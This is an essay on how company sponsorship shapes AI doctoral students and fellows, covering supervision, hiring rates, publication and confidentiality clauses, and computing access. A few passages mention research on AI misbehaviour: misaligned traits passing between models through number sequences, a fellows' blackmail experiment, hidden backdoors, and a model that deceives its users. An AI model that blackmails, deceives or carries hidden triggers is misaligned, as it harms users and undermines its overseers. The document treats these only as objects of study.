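Critics feared that employers would steer professors towards research that helped company profits, but at least one professor expected the opposite. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he (almost certainly LeCun, at the time he joined Facebook) said he would keep his lab, students and postdocs, and would probably move their research towards principles and away from applications. A company job can apparently make a university lab's work more basic. Even so, he expected his new job to change what his lab studied, including the work of students who hadn't taken that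 job.

### What happens in a part-time professor's lab

Patel, Rexford and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research*, describe in more detail how dual affiliation could affect students. They wrote for the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that speaks for computing researchers, and one of the four worked at Microsoft. They interviewed senior academics, company staff and government officials, first about self-driving cars, then about AI and other fields. They acknowledge that they have no detailed objective measures, and they don't list students among their interviewees. Their report is therefore a good guide to possible problems, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

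Professors used to consult for companies about one day a week and during their summers. By 2019, according to Patel and colleagues, many were spending 50% or even 80% of their time at a company, sometimes with no end date. Even some who still worked there only one day a week had signed employment contracts with non-disclosure and non-compete terms.

A company that pays for most of a professor's week is likely to expect more in return. Patel and colleagues worry that it will want the professor to steer their research, and perhaps their students' research, towards its products and deadlines. A student whose thesis needs computers or data that only the company has may also have to stay on good terms with it to get the degree. After a disagreement in the third year, the student could lose both these resources and the supervisor's goodwill.

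Patel and colleagues also heard that some students who weren't working on company problems quietly complained that they couldn't get time with their professors. They add that students may choose problems related to the company's work to see more of their professors. This can happen without anyone at the company asking for it. If a professor spends four days a week at a company, students with projects there can talk to them on any of those days, but other students have to share the fifth with everyone else. In AI safety, a student might drop a theoretical question and test the company's latest safeguard instead, just to have a supervisor who is around to help.

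Distance can make the problem worse. When Matthews interviewed Zoubin Ghahramani, he was a professor at Cambridge and Uber's chief scientist, and was about to go to San Francisco because of the growing demands of the Uber job. According to *Industry's Influence on Academia* (2020), notes from a Princeton University seminar, Princeton tries to prevent this by requiring joint jobs to be fairly local. It also limits them to three years at a time and renews them only if the professor has stayed involved at the university.

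Some interviewees told Patel and colleagues that students had come to value academic research less after watching their professors become absorbed in industry. Patel and colleagues think it particularly important that students know about a supervisor's ties to companies before joining the lab, but they found that agreements with companies sometimes limited what professors could disclose. They note that medical journals require much fuller disclosure of financial interests than computing does. If computer scientists want to work the way professors of medicine do, as LeCun suggested, they have good reason to adopt medicine's disclosure rules too.

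In 2002, well before the current AI boom, Sheila Slaughter and colleagues described professors using students more deliberately, to build trust with companies. A professor who lends a company a good student earns its confidence, and money and equipment can follow. The student may learn a lot and enjoy the work, but it is hard for them to turn down a project, or to report that it isn't going well, if the professor's relationship with the company depends on it.

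### When the company supplies the supervisor

A company can make up for a professor's absence by providing a mentor of its own. According to Patel and colleagues, company staff sometimes share the supervision of a doctorate, and sometimes they may take over the mentoring entirely. The mentor may know more than the professor about how a system behaves in practice, but may not be qualified to supervise a doctorate, or may not notice when the student's interests differ from the company's. Patel and colleagues think the arrangement can work only if company mentors treat students as students first, and not as employees.

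Google offered to advise Princeton's doctoral students as well as fund research, reasoning that the department could then admit more of them. The seminar's speaker thought that this was "beyond our comfort zone" and that every student should have a Princeton adviser. The speaker also mentioned a graduate student who had to spend a year at a company without knowing the project in advance, and was wary of sending students to people who didn't publish. These are one person's views, from informal notes, but they suggest that a student needs, at a minimum, an adviser who doesn't work for the sponsor. Lab fellows don't have one unless they are also enrolled in a degree.

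Some company mentors may do too little rather than too much. For *An Empirical Exploration on the Supervision of PhD Students*, Enoiu (2019) interviewed three supervisors and four doctoral students at Mälardalen University in Sweden who worked closely with software companies. The interviewees complained that the companies gave little feedback, had false expectations of the students and didn't support their study plans. They also found it hard to balance the company's expectations against those of research, and to tell whether a problem was a research question or an engineering task.

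None of the ten difficulties that Enoiu lists involves a company imposing a topic or blocking a result. Several interviewees valued having more than one supervisor early on, and working with real data and the company's engineers. Seven people at one university are far too few to show how company supervision usually goes, and software testing is less sensitive than research into whether a company's AI model is dangerous. Still, giving the professor more power would do little for a student who can't get an answer from the company mentor, which is a different problem from having a mentor who interferes.

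Universities differ in how much they do about supervisors' own ties to companies. The Max Planck Society, Germany's network for basic research, doesn't allow joint appointments because it wants to set its own ethical rules, its president told Matthews. This avoids the conflict of interest, but the society may lose researchers who want both jobs.

The University of Washington took the opposite approach in its computer science school, where 19 of the 75 tenure-track professors had joint jobs in January 2024. They can spend up to a third of their time on leave at a company indefinitely, subject to annual review, or up to half for four years, after which they must go back to a third or resign half of their university post. Students who work with these professors as part of the industry job get an additional faculty adviser.

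That last rule probably helps the student most, because it gives them someone to consult about a dispute with the company. With a quarter of the professors in joint jobs, the school would need to make sure that the additional adviser doesn't work for the same company. Lazowska told UIDP that there had been no significant problems. He is well placed to know, but he also supports the scheme, and a student who depends on a supervisor for references may not complain to the department.

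### The hope of a job

At least 35% of past Anthropic fellows joined the company's staff, and Anthropic says it has helped many others find full-time safety jobs elsewhere. Students and fellows who hope for a job at their sponsor have a reason to please it, regardless of who supervises them.

A high hiring rate would make sense if the fellowship is good training. Anthropic can also watch fellows do research for four months and hire those who do well, which is a much better test than an interview. But the rate would also be high if fellows chose projects and worded conclusions with a job in mind, and the company hired those who fitted in best. Some fellows would have joined Anthropic anyway.

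Anthropic could measure the last effect by comparing fellows who narrowly won a place with applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in ability and in how much they want to work there. If 35% of the first group and 15% of the second joined the company within two years, the fellowship would have raised the chance of joining by about 20 percentage points. However, this comparison can't separate training from influence, since both would make fellows more likely to get a job there.

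To tell whether Anthropic hires fellows for the quality of their research or for its conclusions, someone would have to examine the research. Outside experts could grade each fellow's work without knowing who wrote it or whom the company hired. Imagine 100 fellows with equal grades, half of whom reached conclusions awkward for Anthropic. If it hired 35 of them and cared only about quality, we would expect 17 or 18 from each half. If it hired 25 from one half and 10 from the other, quality could not explain the difference.

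Equal hiring wouldn't rule out influence, because fellows might have avoided awkward projects from the start. A further test would compare the projects chosen by fellows who want a job with those chosen by people who have a secure post to return to. The professors in Anthropic's new residency might be a suitable comparison group, though their greater age and experience could also affect their choices. Without comparisons like these, the 35% figure is evidence that many fellows have something to gain from pleasing Anthropic, but not that they change their research to do so.

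The Danish Agency for Science, Technology and Innovation's *The Effect of the Industrial PhD Programme on Employment and Income* (2012) used national registers to trace almost 700 industrial PhD graduates. It matched them with conventional PhD graduates of the same sex, in the same field and with similar work experience before the doctorate. The table gives the results for 2010.

| | Industrial PhDs | Matched conventional PhDs |
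|---|---|---|
| Work in the private sector | 78% | 48% |
| Research and teach in higher education | 10% | 30% |
| Do engineering work | 26% | 15% |
| Average income, all graduates | DKK 636,158 | DKK 597,380 |
| Average income, private sector only | DKK 674,922 | DKK 700,582 |

Industrial PhDs earned about 6% more overall, but only because more of them worked in the private sector, where pay is higher. Within that sector, they earned slightly less than conventional PhDs. This should reassure a Danish student worried about displeasing the host company, since graduates who had no host company earned just as much in the private sector. The 78% also includes everyone who moved to a different firm, so it is only an upper limit on the share who stayed with a private host.

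The agency couldn't match people on their career preferences. Those who choose an industrial doctorate probably want a career in business more than other doctoral students do, and many of them come from a company, so we can't conclude that the doctorate itself drew them away from universities. If it does have that effect, training students in companies could seriously harm a young field like AI safety, because fewer of them would become independent professors who can supervise the next group.

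The difference is likely to be smaller in AI than it was in Denmark in 2010. By 2018, more than half of new AI PhDs were taking industry jobs, according to Computing Research Association figures reported by Axios, so many students without a company supervisor may also have a future employer in mind. A fair test of the industrial doctorate's influence would have to compare its students with these students rather than with students who have no interest in a company job.

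### When the company changes course

A company's priorities can change more than once during a three-year doctorate. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 AI jobs (Associated Press, *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more*, 2025). The cuts affected FAIR and the teams that work on AI products and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, the newer unit that develops Meta's latest language models, which kept hiring. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told staff in a memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" (Nusca, *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*, 2025). Meta encouraged those who lost their jobs to apply for other roles at the company and expected most of them to find one.

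LeCun said in 2018 that FAIR concentrated on long-term research, but the lab has since changed. By his account in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Mark Zuckerberg created TBD Lab in 2025 to connect FAIR with the team behind Meta's Llama models, and FAIR got drawn into short-term objectives. There was also talk of restricting publications. LeCun left to start his own company. A student who had joined FAIR two years earlier for its openness and long-term research could have found both in doubt before finishing the thesis.

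LeCun's departure also supports part of his case for dual affiliation. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs and still a professor at NYU, according to the biography in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. Any students he was advising at NYU could therefore keep him as their professor when he left Meta. An industrial doctoral student whose company mentor leaves, as one of Pierre Fernandez's did, still has an academic supervisor but may lose the person who knows the project best. Lab fellows face less of this risk because a company is less likely to change course during a four-month stay.

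Neither Associated Press nor Nusca mentions FAIR's doctoral students, and it is unclear whether any of them lost a post, mentor or project in the cuts. The European programme itself survived. In June 2026, eight months later, Meta was advertising for a programme manager whose duties would include recruiting new students. The advertisement does not give the number of students or show whether those who started before the cuts were still working on their chosen topics.

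## Who decides what may be published

Whether a company such as Meta can hold back a doctoral student's papers depends mainly on its sponsored research agreement with the university and on the student's employment contract. Companies rarely publish these documents, but governments and universities publish templates that are a good guide to what each side usually asks for.

Most agreements let the company review a manuscript before publication, but its powers vary widely. A right to comment lets it suggest changes, which the researchers can accept or reject. A right to delay lets it hold the paper back for a fixed period, usually to apply for a patent. A right of veto lets it stop the paper or remove a result. The same company may be able to comment on one result and veto another, so a student needs to know who owns each result.

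### Three model contracts

The table compares three model agreements. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Modèle Contrat de collaboration de recherche* (2026) has special wording for CIFRE doctorates. Aalborg University's *Collaborative Agreement on Industrial PhD Project* is for students in the Danish programme. *Model Collaboration Agreement 4A* (2018) is one of the Lambert agreements, which the British government publishes for research partnerships under English law. The range for its publication delay comes from the official guidance, *University and business collaboration agreements*.

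| | France: ministry | Denmark: Aalborg | England: Lambert 4A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's time to respond to a draft | Two months | 10 days | 15 or 30 days |
| Longest delay | 18 months | Three months | Negotiable; from one month to 12 or more |
| Power to stop a paper | Yes, as publication needs its written consent | Only over its own results and confidential knowledge | Over its own results and confidential knowledge, if it can't or won't patent them |
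| Thesis | Defence goes ahead, in private if necessary | Public defence; company can't delay the thesis | Optional clause, in a strong and a weak version |

The French model contract gives each partner a veto. Until six months after the contract ends, neither may publish anything about the project's results without the other's written consent, although no reply within two months counts as consent. The company can also cut or change details that would harm the commercial use of the results, as long as the paper keeps its scientific value. In its notes on the clause, the ministry warns companies that a court could penalise them for abusing their veto. This gives some protection to a university with a legal department, but a student with a year of salary left is unlikely to sue over a conference paper.

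A company may cut details only if publishing them would harm the use of the project's discoveries, so it couldn't easily use this power to remove a finding that makes an existing product look bad. However, it could refuse its consent instead, because the clause doesn't limit the grounds for refusing.

The 18-month delay applies only if a paper contains something that needs protection, such as an invention to patent. The ministry explains that 18 months is the time between filing a patent application and its publication. A company has good reason to file first, since publishing the paper earlier can make the invention unpatentable. Once the company has filed, the paper no longer threatens that application, and the rest of the delay mainly keeps the invention from competitors. Eighteen months is also half of a CIFRE doctorate, so a student who sends the company a paper halfway through might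 not see it published until the employment contract ends.

The ministry had companies in mind when it drew up these model contracts. Its accompanying guide first addresses firms that want to start working with public researchers (French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, 2026). Still, under the contract the company can't reduce its payment if the work disappoints it, so it can't use the research budget to punish an unwelcome result.

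Aalborg's terms are much tighter for the company. The university gives at least 14 days' notice of a paper, and a company that wants a delay has to show that it matters to its chances of protecting intellectual property. But these limits apply to results that the university owns. Each partner owns what it creates and needs the other's consent to publish the other's results. The student is the company's employee, so a paper based on the student's findings might need the company's agreement, while a professor can publish their own findings after three months at most. Either partner can publish a jointly owned result without the other, provided this doesn't interfere with the student's degree.

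Under the Lambert model agreements, a company that contributes more gets more rights. Only one of the seven two-party agreements, the one for contract research, rules out academic publication completely. Agreement 4A allows publication, but the veto it contains could matter a great deal in safety research. If a company lent a university an unreleased model and a student found that it deceived its users, the finding could belong to the company, because one optional definition in the agreement gives the company every result directly related to the characteristics of what it supplied. Nobody can patent the fact that a model is deceptive, so the company could keep the finding secret indefinitely. The partners could choose a different definition, and a student who found the same fault in a public product would have a stronger case for publishing.

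None of the three publication clauses covers papers that explain how to defeat a model's safeguards, a common problem in AI safety. A company can reasonably ask for time to fix the fault before publication. The delays in these clauses are meant to protect intellectual property, so the partners would need to agree on a separate period for repairs, ideally before anyone finds a fault.

### Why the thesis has more protection than a paper

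A university can't award a doctorate for work its examiners can't read, so a thesis often faces looser restrictions than a paper. In France, the company can't prevent the defence, but the university must hold it behind closed doors when this is necessary to keep results confidential. The student can therefore earn the degree before the findings are public.

Danish students must defend their theses in public. At Aalborg University, only the university can set the date, which must be within three months of submission. It can postpone the defence to protect intellectual property, but any delay beyond three months needs the student's consent. Aarhus University's *Cooperation on the Industrial PhD Programme* (2017) tells companies that the thesis must be available to the public in good time before the defence. Examiners will assess only the public part, so a student gets no credit for a chapter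 the company keeps confidential. Aarhus therefore wants the partners to settle questions of confidentiality before the project starts, and any that remain before the student submits the thesis.

A university, like a company, may have a financial interest in delaying publication. DTU Biosustain, a research centre at the Technical University of Denmark, warns students in its handbook, *PhD submission and defence*, that a pending patent may force them to postpone. The centre's own business office gives the directions.

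The Lambert guidance offers partners two thesis clauses. Under the first, nothing in the agreement stops the student from submitting the thesis, the university from examining it or the library from receiving a copy. The company can only require external examiners and readers to sign confidentiality undertakings. Under the second, the student needs the company's written consent to include any result the company owns. A student who had spent three years on such results could have very little to submit.

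In the United States, publication clauses generally cover theses as well as journal articles and conference talks, according to UIDP. A student there whose professor has a contract with a company should therefore check whether the thesis is exempt.

Even a strong thesis clause is of limited help to other researchers. AI researchers mostly read conference papers and preprints, and a thesis may come out years after its first results. If a company delays the papers but allows the thesis, the student can still graduate on time, but the findings may reach the field too late to affect the models they describe.

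### Confidential information, code and data

A company can limit a paper without using its right of review, because the student must also keep its confidential information secret. Under the French model, this duty lasts for the length of the contract and five years afterwards. Under Aalborg's, it lasts for three years after the project. A French research contract on the website of the Département d'Ille-et-Vilaine sets ten years from disclosure. The ministry advises that confidentiality shouldn't prevent researchers from publishing company information that readers need to understand the results. This would help an AI student whose findings make little sense without a description of the model's training data.

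Ownership of code can be just as important, since other researchers may need the code to check a result. Under Aalborg's model, the company takes over the copyright in any computer program the student writes for the doctorate. The student could publish a paper about a new safety test and still need the company's permission to release the test's code.

Under the French terms, who owns software depends on how the student builds it. If the student makes small changes to a company's program, the changes belong to the company. If the student writes a new program, or adds a part that can work at least partly on its own, both partners own it equally. An AI student would therefore have a better claim to a separate tool for testing a model than to a modification of the company's training code. But the company has the exclusive right to exploit joint results in its own field of business, so releasing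 the tool as open source, which lets competitors use it commercially, would probably need the company's agreement.

The Lambert guidance notes that copyright in software needs no registration, so protecting it doesn't justify delaying a paper. Data can be more of a problem. Aalborg's agreement treats data that a company supplies as equipment, which the company still owns and gets back when the agreement ends. If someone challenges the thesis a year later, its author may no longer be able to rerun the analysis.

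CIFRE partners have had to cover these matters in a contract since at least 2009, according to conditions that the University of Corsica (2009) reproduces. But the student often has little power to negotiate, because the company and the university are the main parties and both want the project to begin.

### How often sponsors restrict publication

Clauses like these are common. Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, in *Delay and secrecy*, cite a survey of 112 firms that license university inventions, in which 90% of the university contracts included a delay clause. In a separate study of 130 French public laboratories, 55% accepted clauses that could delay publication and 53% accepted clauses that could suppress information. These figures cover what companies are allowed to do, and companies may rarely use the powers they routinely ask for.

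Czarnitzki and colleagues used a 2008 online survey of German academics with doctorates who worked at universities or public research institutes. Respondents reported whether outside funding had led to a delay in publishing their research, or to a partial or complete ban on publishing it. Of the 1,060 people with complete answers, 856 had outside funding, and 341 of those had some from industry. The table shows their answers and the average number of journal articles in each group.

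| Most severe restriction | Some industry funding: share of researchers | Average articles | Only other outside funding: share of researchers | Average articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 34.6 | 85% | 22.0 |
| Delay | 9% | 34.9 | 7% | 21.1 |
| Partial or complete ban | 41% | 15.0 | 7% | 16.8 |

Researchers with industry money were about six times as likely to report a ban. Differences between fields explain some of this, since engineers get more industry money and also made up over half of the industry-funded researchers who reported bans. Czarnitzki and colleagues therefore adjusted for field, institution, seniority, patents and the size of the research budget, as well as possible differences between people who accept outside funding and those who don't. After these adjustments, a ten-percentage-point increase in industry's share of a researcher's outside funding raised an average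 researcher's probability of a delay or ban from 25.3% to 29.7%.

This is good evidence of a link, but the study can't fully separate the effect of the money from the effect of the kind of work that attracts it. Someone developing a new engine part, for example, may both seek company funding and expect to keep some details secret. To address this, Czarnitzki and colleagues used two factors meant to affect how much industry funding researchers received without directly affecting their secrecy. These were gender and researchers' opinions of how transparently the European Union's referees had judged their grant proposals, on the theory that people who distrusted the referees would turn to companies. The link remained, but the two factors predicted industry funding only weakly (the F-statistic was 5.3, and economists usually want at least 10), so this check adds little. Czarnitzki and colleagues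 do not claim to have proved causation.

The survey also can't measure how much information was withheld from the public. A partial ban might cover one temperature setting or the main result, and a researcher with ten projects could report a ban that applied to only one of them. The survey had no question about whether sponsors had suppressed findings because they were unfavourable.

The respondents were mostly established academics, with an average age of almost 50 and 84% tenured, so they were very different from doctoral students or lab fellows. In the adjusted results, research group leaders and people with more publications were less likely to face restrictions, perhaps because they could bargain harder. If so, a student negotiating alone would do worse than these academics, although one with a good thesis clause might do better because a professor's next paper has no equivalent protection.

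### More papers and more secrecy

However, in the best-known comparison of doctoral projects, *Does working with industry come at a price?* (Salimi, Bekkers and Frenken, 2015), collaborative projects produced more publications and patents than ordinary ones, and both were cited more. The study covered 448 doctorates at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Salimi and colleagues concluded that universities seem to have no reason to hold back from such projects.

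In *Measuring efficiency of university-industry Ph.D. projects using best worst method*, Salimi and Rezaei (2016) study a population much closer to industrial doctorates than the German survey's. They define a collaborative doctorate as a three- or four-year project in which a university, a firm and a doctoral candidate work together. This is slightly broader than an industrial doctorate, because the company doesn't have to employ or pay the student.

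A company partnership can easily increase both the number of papers a doctoral student publishes and the amount of research kept secret. The company can provide equipment, engineers and interesting problems that help a student write six papers instead of four, then block publication of one. The student still publishes five, more than a colleague without a company partner, and a publication count would not include the blocked paper.

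The German survey shows the same pattern. Researchers with industry funding had published about 27 journal articles on average, against roughly 22 for those with only other outside funding, even though far more of them reported bans. But that higher average hides a large group who published much less. Industry-funded researchers who had faced a ban averaged 15 articles, compared with about 35 for those who hadn't. We can't attribute the whole gap to the bans, because engineers may publish fewer journal articles anyway.

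The students' ability could also explain Salimi's result. Suppose that strong students publish six papers each and other students four, whether or not they work with a company. If 70% of the students on company projects are strong, compared with 40% of the rest, those on company projects will average 5.4 papers and the others 4.8. Even if the company blocked one paper in ten, its students would still average 4.86, slightly more than the others.

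Companies and funders select strong students. In Denmark, Innovationsfonden normally requires industrial doctoral candidates to have scored at least 10 for the master's thesis, on a scale that goes up to 12. Candidates with foreign degrees normally have to be in the top 30% of their year. Eindhoven's partners may not have applied rules like these, but a company has strong reason to be selective about someone it will work with for several years.

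Two further findings by Salimi and colleagues make it less likely that company supervision generally helps. The advantage appeared only in projects with Philips, the electronics company, and with public research organisations, which are not companies. It also disappeared when they counted only top publications. Philips may have picked the best students, or its laboratories may have been unusually good places to do research. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing students with similar grades and the same professors. Either way, a result that depends on Philips is a poor basis for predicting what happens to students at an AI company.

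A study of University of California inventions often comes up in the same argument, though it measures licensing and patent citations. Brian Wright of Berkeley and his colleagues examined 12,516 inventions that researchers submitted to the university's technology transfer offices between 1990 and 2005, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Academic Inventions Funded by Industry Benefit Innovation*. Industry had at least partly funded nearly 1,500 of them. Campus Technology's *Corporate-Sponsored Research Just as Accessible as Government Research* gives the main results. The share licensed exclusively was 74% for corporate-sponsored inventions and 76% for those with only public funding. About half of the exclusive licences for corporate-sponsored inventions seemed to go to companies other than the sponsor. Later patents cited corporate-sponsored inventions an average of 12.8 times each and federally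 sponsored ones 5.6 times.

This is strong evidence against the idea that sponsors always keep others from using the inventions they fund, but much weaker evidence about publication. The study starts with inventions that researchers had already reported, and a licence determines who may use an invention, not who may read about it. A finding that a product is dangerous usually isn't an invention, so it wouldn't appear in the data. Wright and his colleagues warned that the tobacco, food and drug industries had suppressed unfavourable research. They also noted that the University of California's reputation gives it more bargaining power than most universities have.

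### What AI companies allow

Students at AI companies have some reason to expect that they can publish their work openly. Meta expects open science from its doctoral students, and the companies in the Berkeley commons planned to publish everything. Meta also lists "producing publications" among a doctoral student's responsibilities, so blocking a student's papers would prevent the student from doing part of the job. In a dispute, though, the student would need a contract that sets a deadline for the company's decision on publication.

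Other AI companies have become less open. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by the directors of Stanford's AI institute, HAI, and a colleague, reports that Google DeepMind no longer publishes technical details of its leading models. It says the company has also introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review of papers to protect its competitive position, and that OpenAI and other corporate labs increasingly prefer blog posts and product releases to peer-reviewed papers. The directors are arguing for more investment in universities, which gives them a reason to portray corporate labs as closed, but the changes they describe are specific.

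Stanford HAI does not discuss whether DeepMind's rules apply to students, and it is unclear whether any of these companies has a separate policy for them in 2026. Meta's June 2026 advertisement for a doctoral programme manager does not mention embargoes or who makes the final decision on publication plans.

Stricter rules could affect students even if they weren't written for students. Under Aalborg University's model, an industrial doctoral student must follow the company's rules for its employees. If those rules included a six-month embargo, they would conflict with the three-month limit on delaying the university's papers, and the partners would have to decide which applied to a paper the student and professor wrote together. A student at Berkeley has no company employment contract, but might write a paper with a company mentor who needs permission to publish. The student would have to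 wait for that permission or publish without the mentor's name and contribution.

A six-month embargo would be a nuisance in a three-year doctorate, but it would outlast a lab fellowship and leave the fellow with no paper to show when applying for jobs. Anthropic seems to want to avoid this, since the goal of a project in its call for the May and July 2026 fellowship cohorts is "a public output", such as a paper submission. Fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, so most have little confidential information that the company would need to protect.

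Anthropic reports that over 80% of its early fellows produced papers, which is encouraging. If all those papers were published, fewer than one in five early fellows published nothing, and some of them probably had projects that failed or took too long rather than work that was held back. The figure for the whole programme is over 65%, which is less reassuring, though it may still rise.

Neither percentage rules out smaller changes, because a fellow who removed one awkward experiment at a mentor's request would still count as having published. The call doesn't set out any terms for pre-publication review, so an applicant can't tell from it whether Anthropic may comment on a paper, delay it or stop it. To assess the company's influence, outsiders would need to know how many manuscripts it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what changed between the draft and the published paper.

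## Access to computing power and to models

Doctoral students' experiments on AI models can be expensive, mostly because of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run the models. Training a model from scratch can take several GPUs days or weeks. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually takes less computing. Researchers also need computing to put large numbers of questions to a model, so they either run it on GPUs themselves or pay fees to the company that runs it. Some experiments also require a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a company keeps the weights private, students can't run those experiments on its model, however much computing power they have.

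One project by Anthropic's fellows illustrates how the need for computing power adds up. As Anthropic describes it, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and the fellows trained a "student" model on them. The student acquired the preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both models came from the same base model. To establish that the base model mattered, the fellows had to try different pairs of models, generating more number sequences and training another student for each pair.

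### Three levels of access

A researcher using a public interface sends text to a model and reads the replies, which is enough for behavioural testing. An outsider could run a version of the Anthropic fellows' blackmail experiment, for example. However, such tests have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

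Anyone can download an open-weight model, so researchers can examine its internal workings, as interpretability research requires. Anthropic's fellows developed a way to graph some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and released the code. Other researchers can use it to trace these steps in the models it supports, change one internal feature and see how the answer changes. Researchers can also fine-tune an open-weight model to bring out harmful abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal, which gives a better estimate of the worst it could do.

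Researchers with internal access can use a company's unreleased models, weights, training data or logs to study how its training shapes a model. If a model starts hiding its mistakes after an update, an outsider can document the behaviour, but someone with the training data, the logs and copies of the model saved during training could work out which stage caused it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such access as highly limited for outsiders and dependent on the developer's discretion. Government institutes in the United States and Britain, which have much more bargaining power than a doctoral student, have had deeper access to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, as have the non-profits METR and Apollo Research in pilot projects.

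Students can study training without a company's help if they work with small models. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, worked out how long it would take to reproduce several models on university hardware. One was Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters whose developers published the details of its training. The original run took three days on 64 GPUs. With better settings, four GPUs of a type common in universities could train the model in 18 days. A student could use such a run to study how a behaviour develops during training, unless the behaviour appears only in much larger models.

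### What $60,000 and $10,000 will buy

An Anthropic fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over four months. By comparison, the *Technical PhD Fellowships* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, provide $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing. They support doctoral students who work on preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and also cover five years of tuition and an annual stipend of $40,000 in the United States, Britain and Canada. The $10,000 is probably a single sum for the whole doctorate, because the institute describes only the stipend as annual.

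Renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table converts both sums at that price. The figures for training runs are based on timings from Khandelwal and colleagues, who took about 4, 15 and 32 days to train the three sizes of Pythia model on eight H100s.

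| | Anthropic fellow | Future of Life Institute fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | $60,000 for computing | $10,000 for all research expenses |
| H100 hours | About 20,300 | About 3,400 |
| Full training runs, 1 billion parameters | 26 | 4 |
| Full training runs, 2.8 billion parameters | 7 | 1 |
| Full training runs, 6.9 billion parameters | 3 | None |

The Anthropic fellow could run seven H100s continuously for four months, while the doctoral student's $10,000 could run one for a little over four and a half months, leaving nothing for travel or the rest of the degree. Spread over five years, $10,000 is about $167 a month, one-ninetieth of the fellow's monthly allowance. Even if the institute paid $10,000 every year, the student would receive less in five years than the fellow does in four months.

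These figures exaggerate the difference in one respect, because a doctoral student can usually use the university's own GPUs in addition to the $10,000. The number of hours also depends on the rental price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while a typical advertised price was $3.53. At the advertised price, the fellow would get about 17,000 hours and the student 2,800. A fellow would also spend some of the money on queries to commercial models, so GPU-hours are only a common unit for comparing the budgets.

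Anyone renting GPUs with a fixed grant is also exposed to price rises and shortages. Earlier in 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that H100 rental prices had risen 40%. The price history in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks some H100 rentals as sold out from February to April. A company with its own GPUs can protect its students from both problems.

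Renting GPUs is poor value for a university that can plan ahead. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with two H100s at $60,000 in 2024. If it ran constantly, it would supply as many GPU-hours in 14 months as the Anthropic fellow could rent for the same money, not counting electricity and staff costs. Other students could then use it for years. But a student who needs seven GPUs this month can't wait 14 months, and a sponsor can provide them immediately.

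### What sponsorship doesn't buy

Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's have no internal access, so anyone with the same computing budget could do most of what these fellows do. A university or charity could provide that budget, but would find it harder to provide a substitute for the company mentor.

A Berkeley student on a joint project with Microsoft is in a similar position. Microsoft Research doesn't say how much computing power it provides, and it doesn't mention unreleased models.

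An industrial doctoral student could get much more. Meta, for example, can give a student on its staff internal access without sending anything outside the company. It is unclear how often Meta does this, and it doesn't appear to have published a computing budget for its doctoral students or a list of the models they may use. Meta's use of Pierre Fernandez's watermarks in its products suggests that he worked closely with the teams that built those products, but we can't tell from this what he could use as a student.

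Internal access can also somewhat restrict a student's freedom to publish, since the contract may give the company ownership of any findings about an unreleased model. A lab fellow who uses only the public interface sees less but may be freer to report what they find.

### The gap between companies and universities

Sponsors have this much to offer because companies have far more computing power than universities. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson made the best-known case for this in *Science* in 2023. According to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a notice from Thompson and Ahmed's research group, they argued that companies increasingly dominated computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, the three main ingredients of modern AI research.

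These figures, mostly from around 2020 and 2021, are now old, but they show how quickly the balance between industry and academia had changed. Eastwood reports in *Study*, an article for MIT's business school, that industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. About 70% of people with AI doctorates took jobs in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. In 2021, US government agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, the same amount Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

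Universities have almost stopped producing the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most computing power for their time, the share built by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of notable models of any size, and the research group Epoch AI could find none from a university (Allen and Taufer, 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*).

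Studying AI does not always require building a model, so surveys of the computing available to academics are more relevant to doctoral students than the computing needed to build one. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024, and about 60% of respondents were doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's computers at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. The survey was small, and it spread partly by word of mouth and on Twitter, so it may have attracted people with complaints.

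Four GPUs isn't unusually few for published research, though. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and surveyed authors reported a median project length of 123 days, almost exactly as long as an Anthropic fellowship. Renting four H100s non-stop for 123 days would cost about $35,000 at the November price. Few projects run their GPUs constantly, so an Anthropic fellow probably has more computing power than a typical published project needed.

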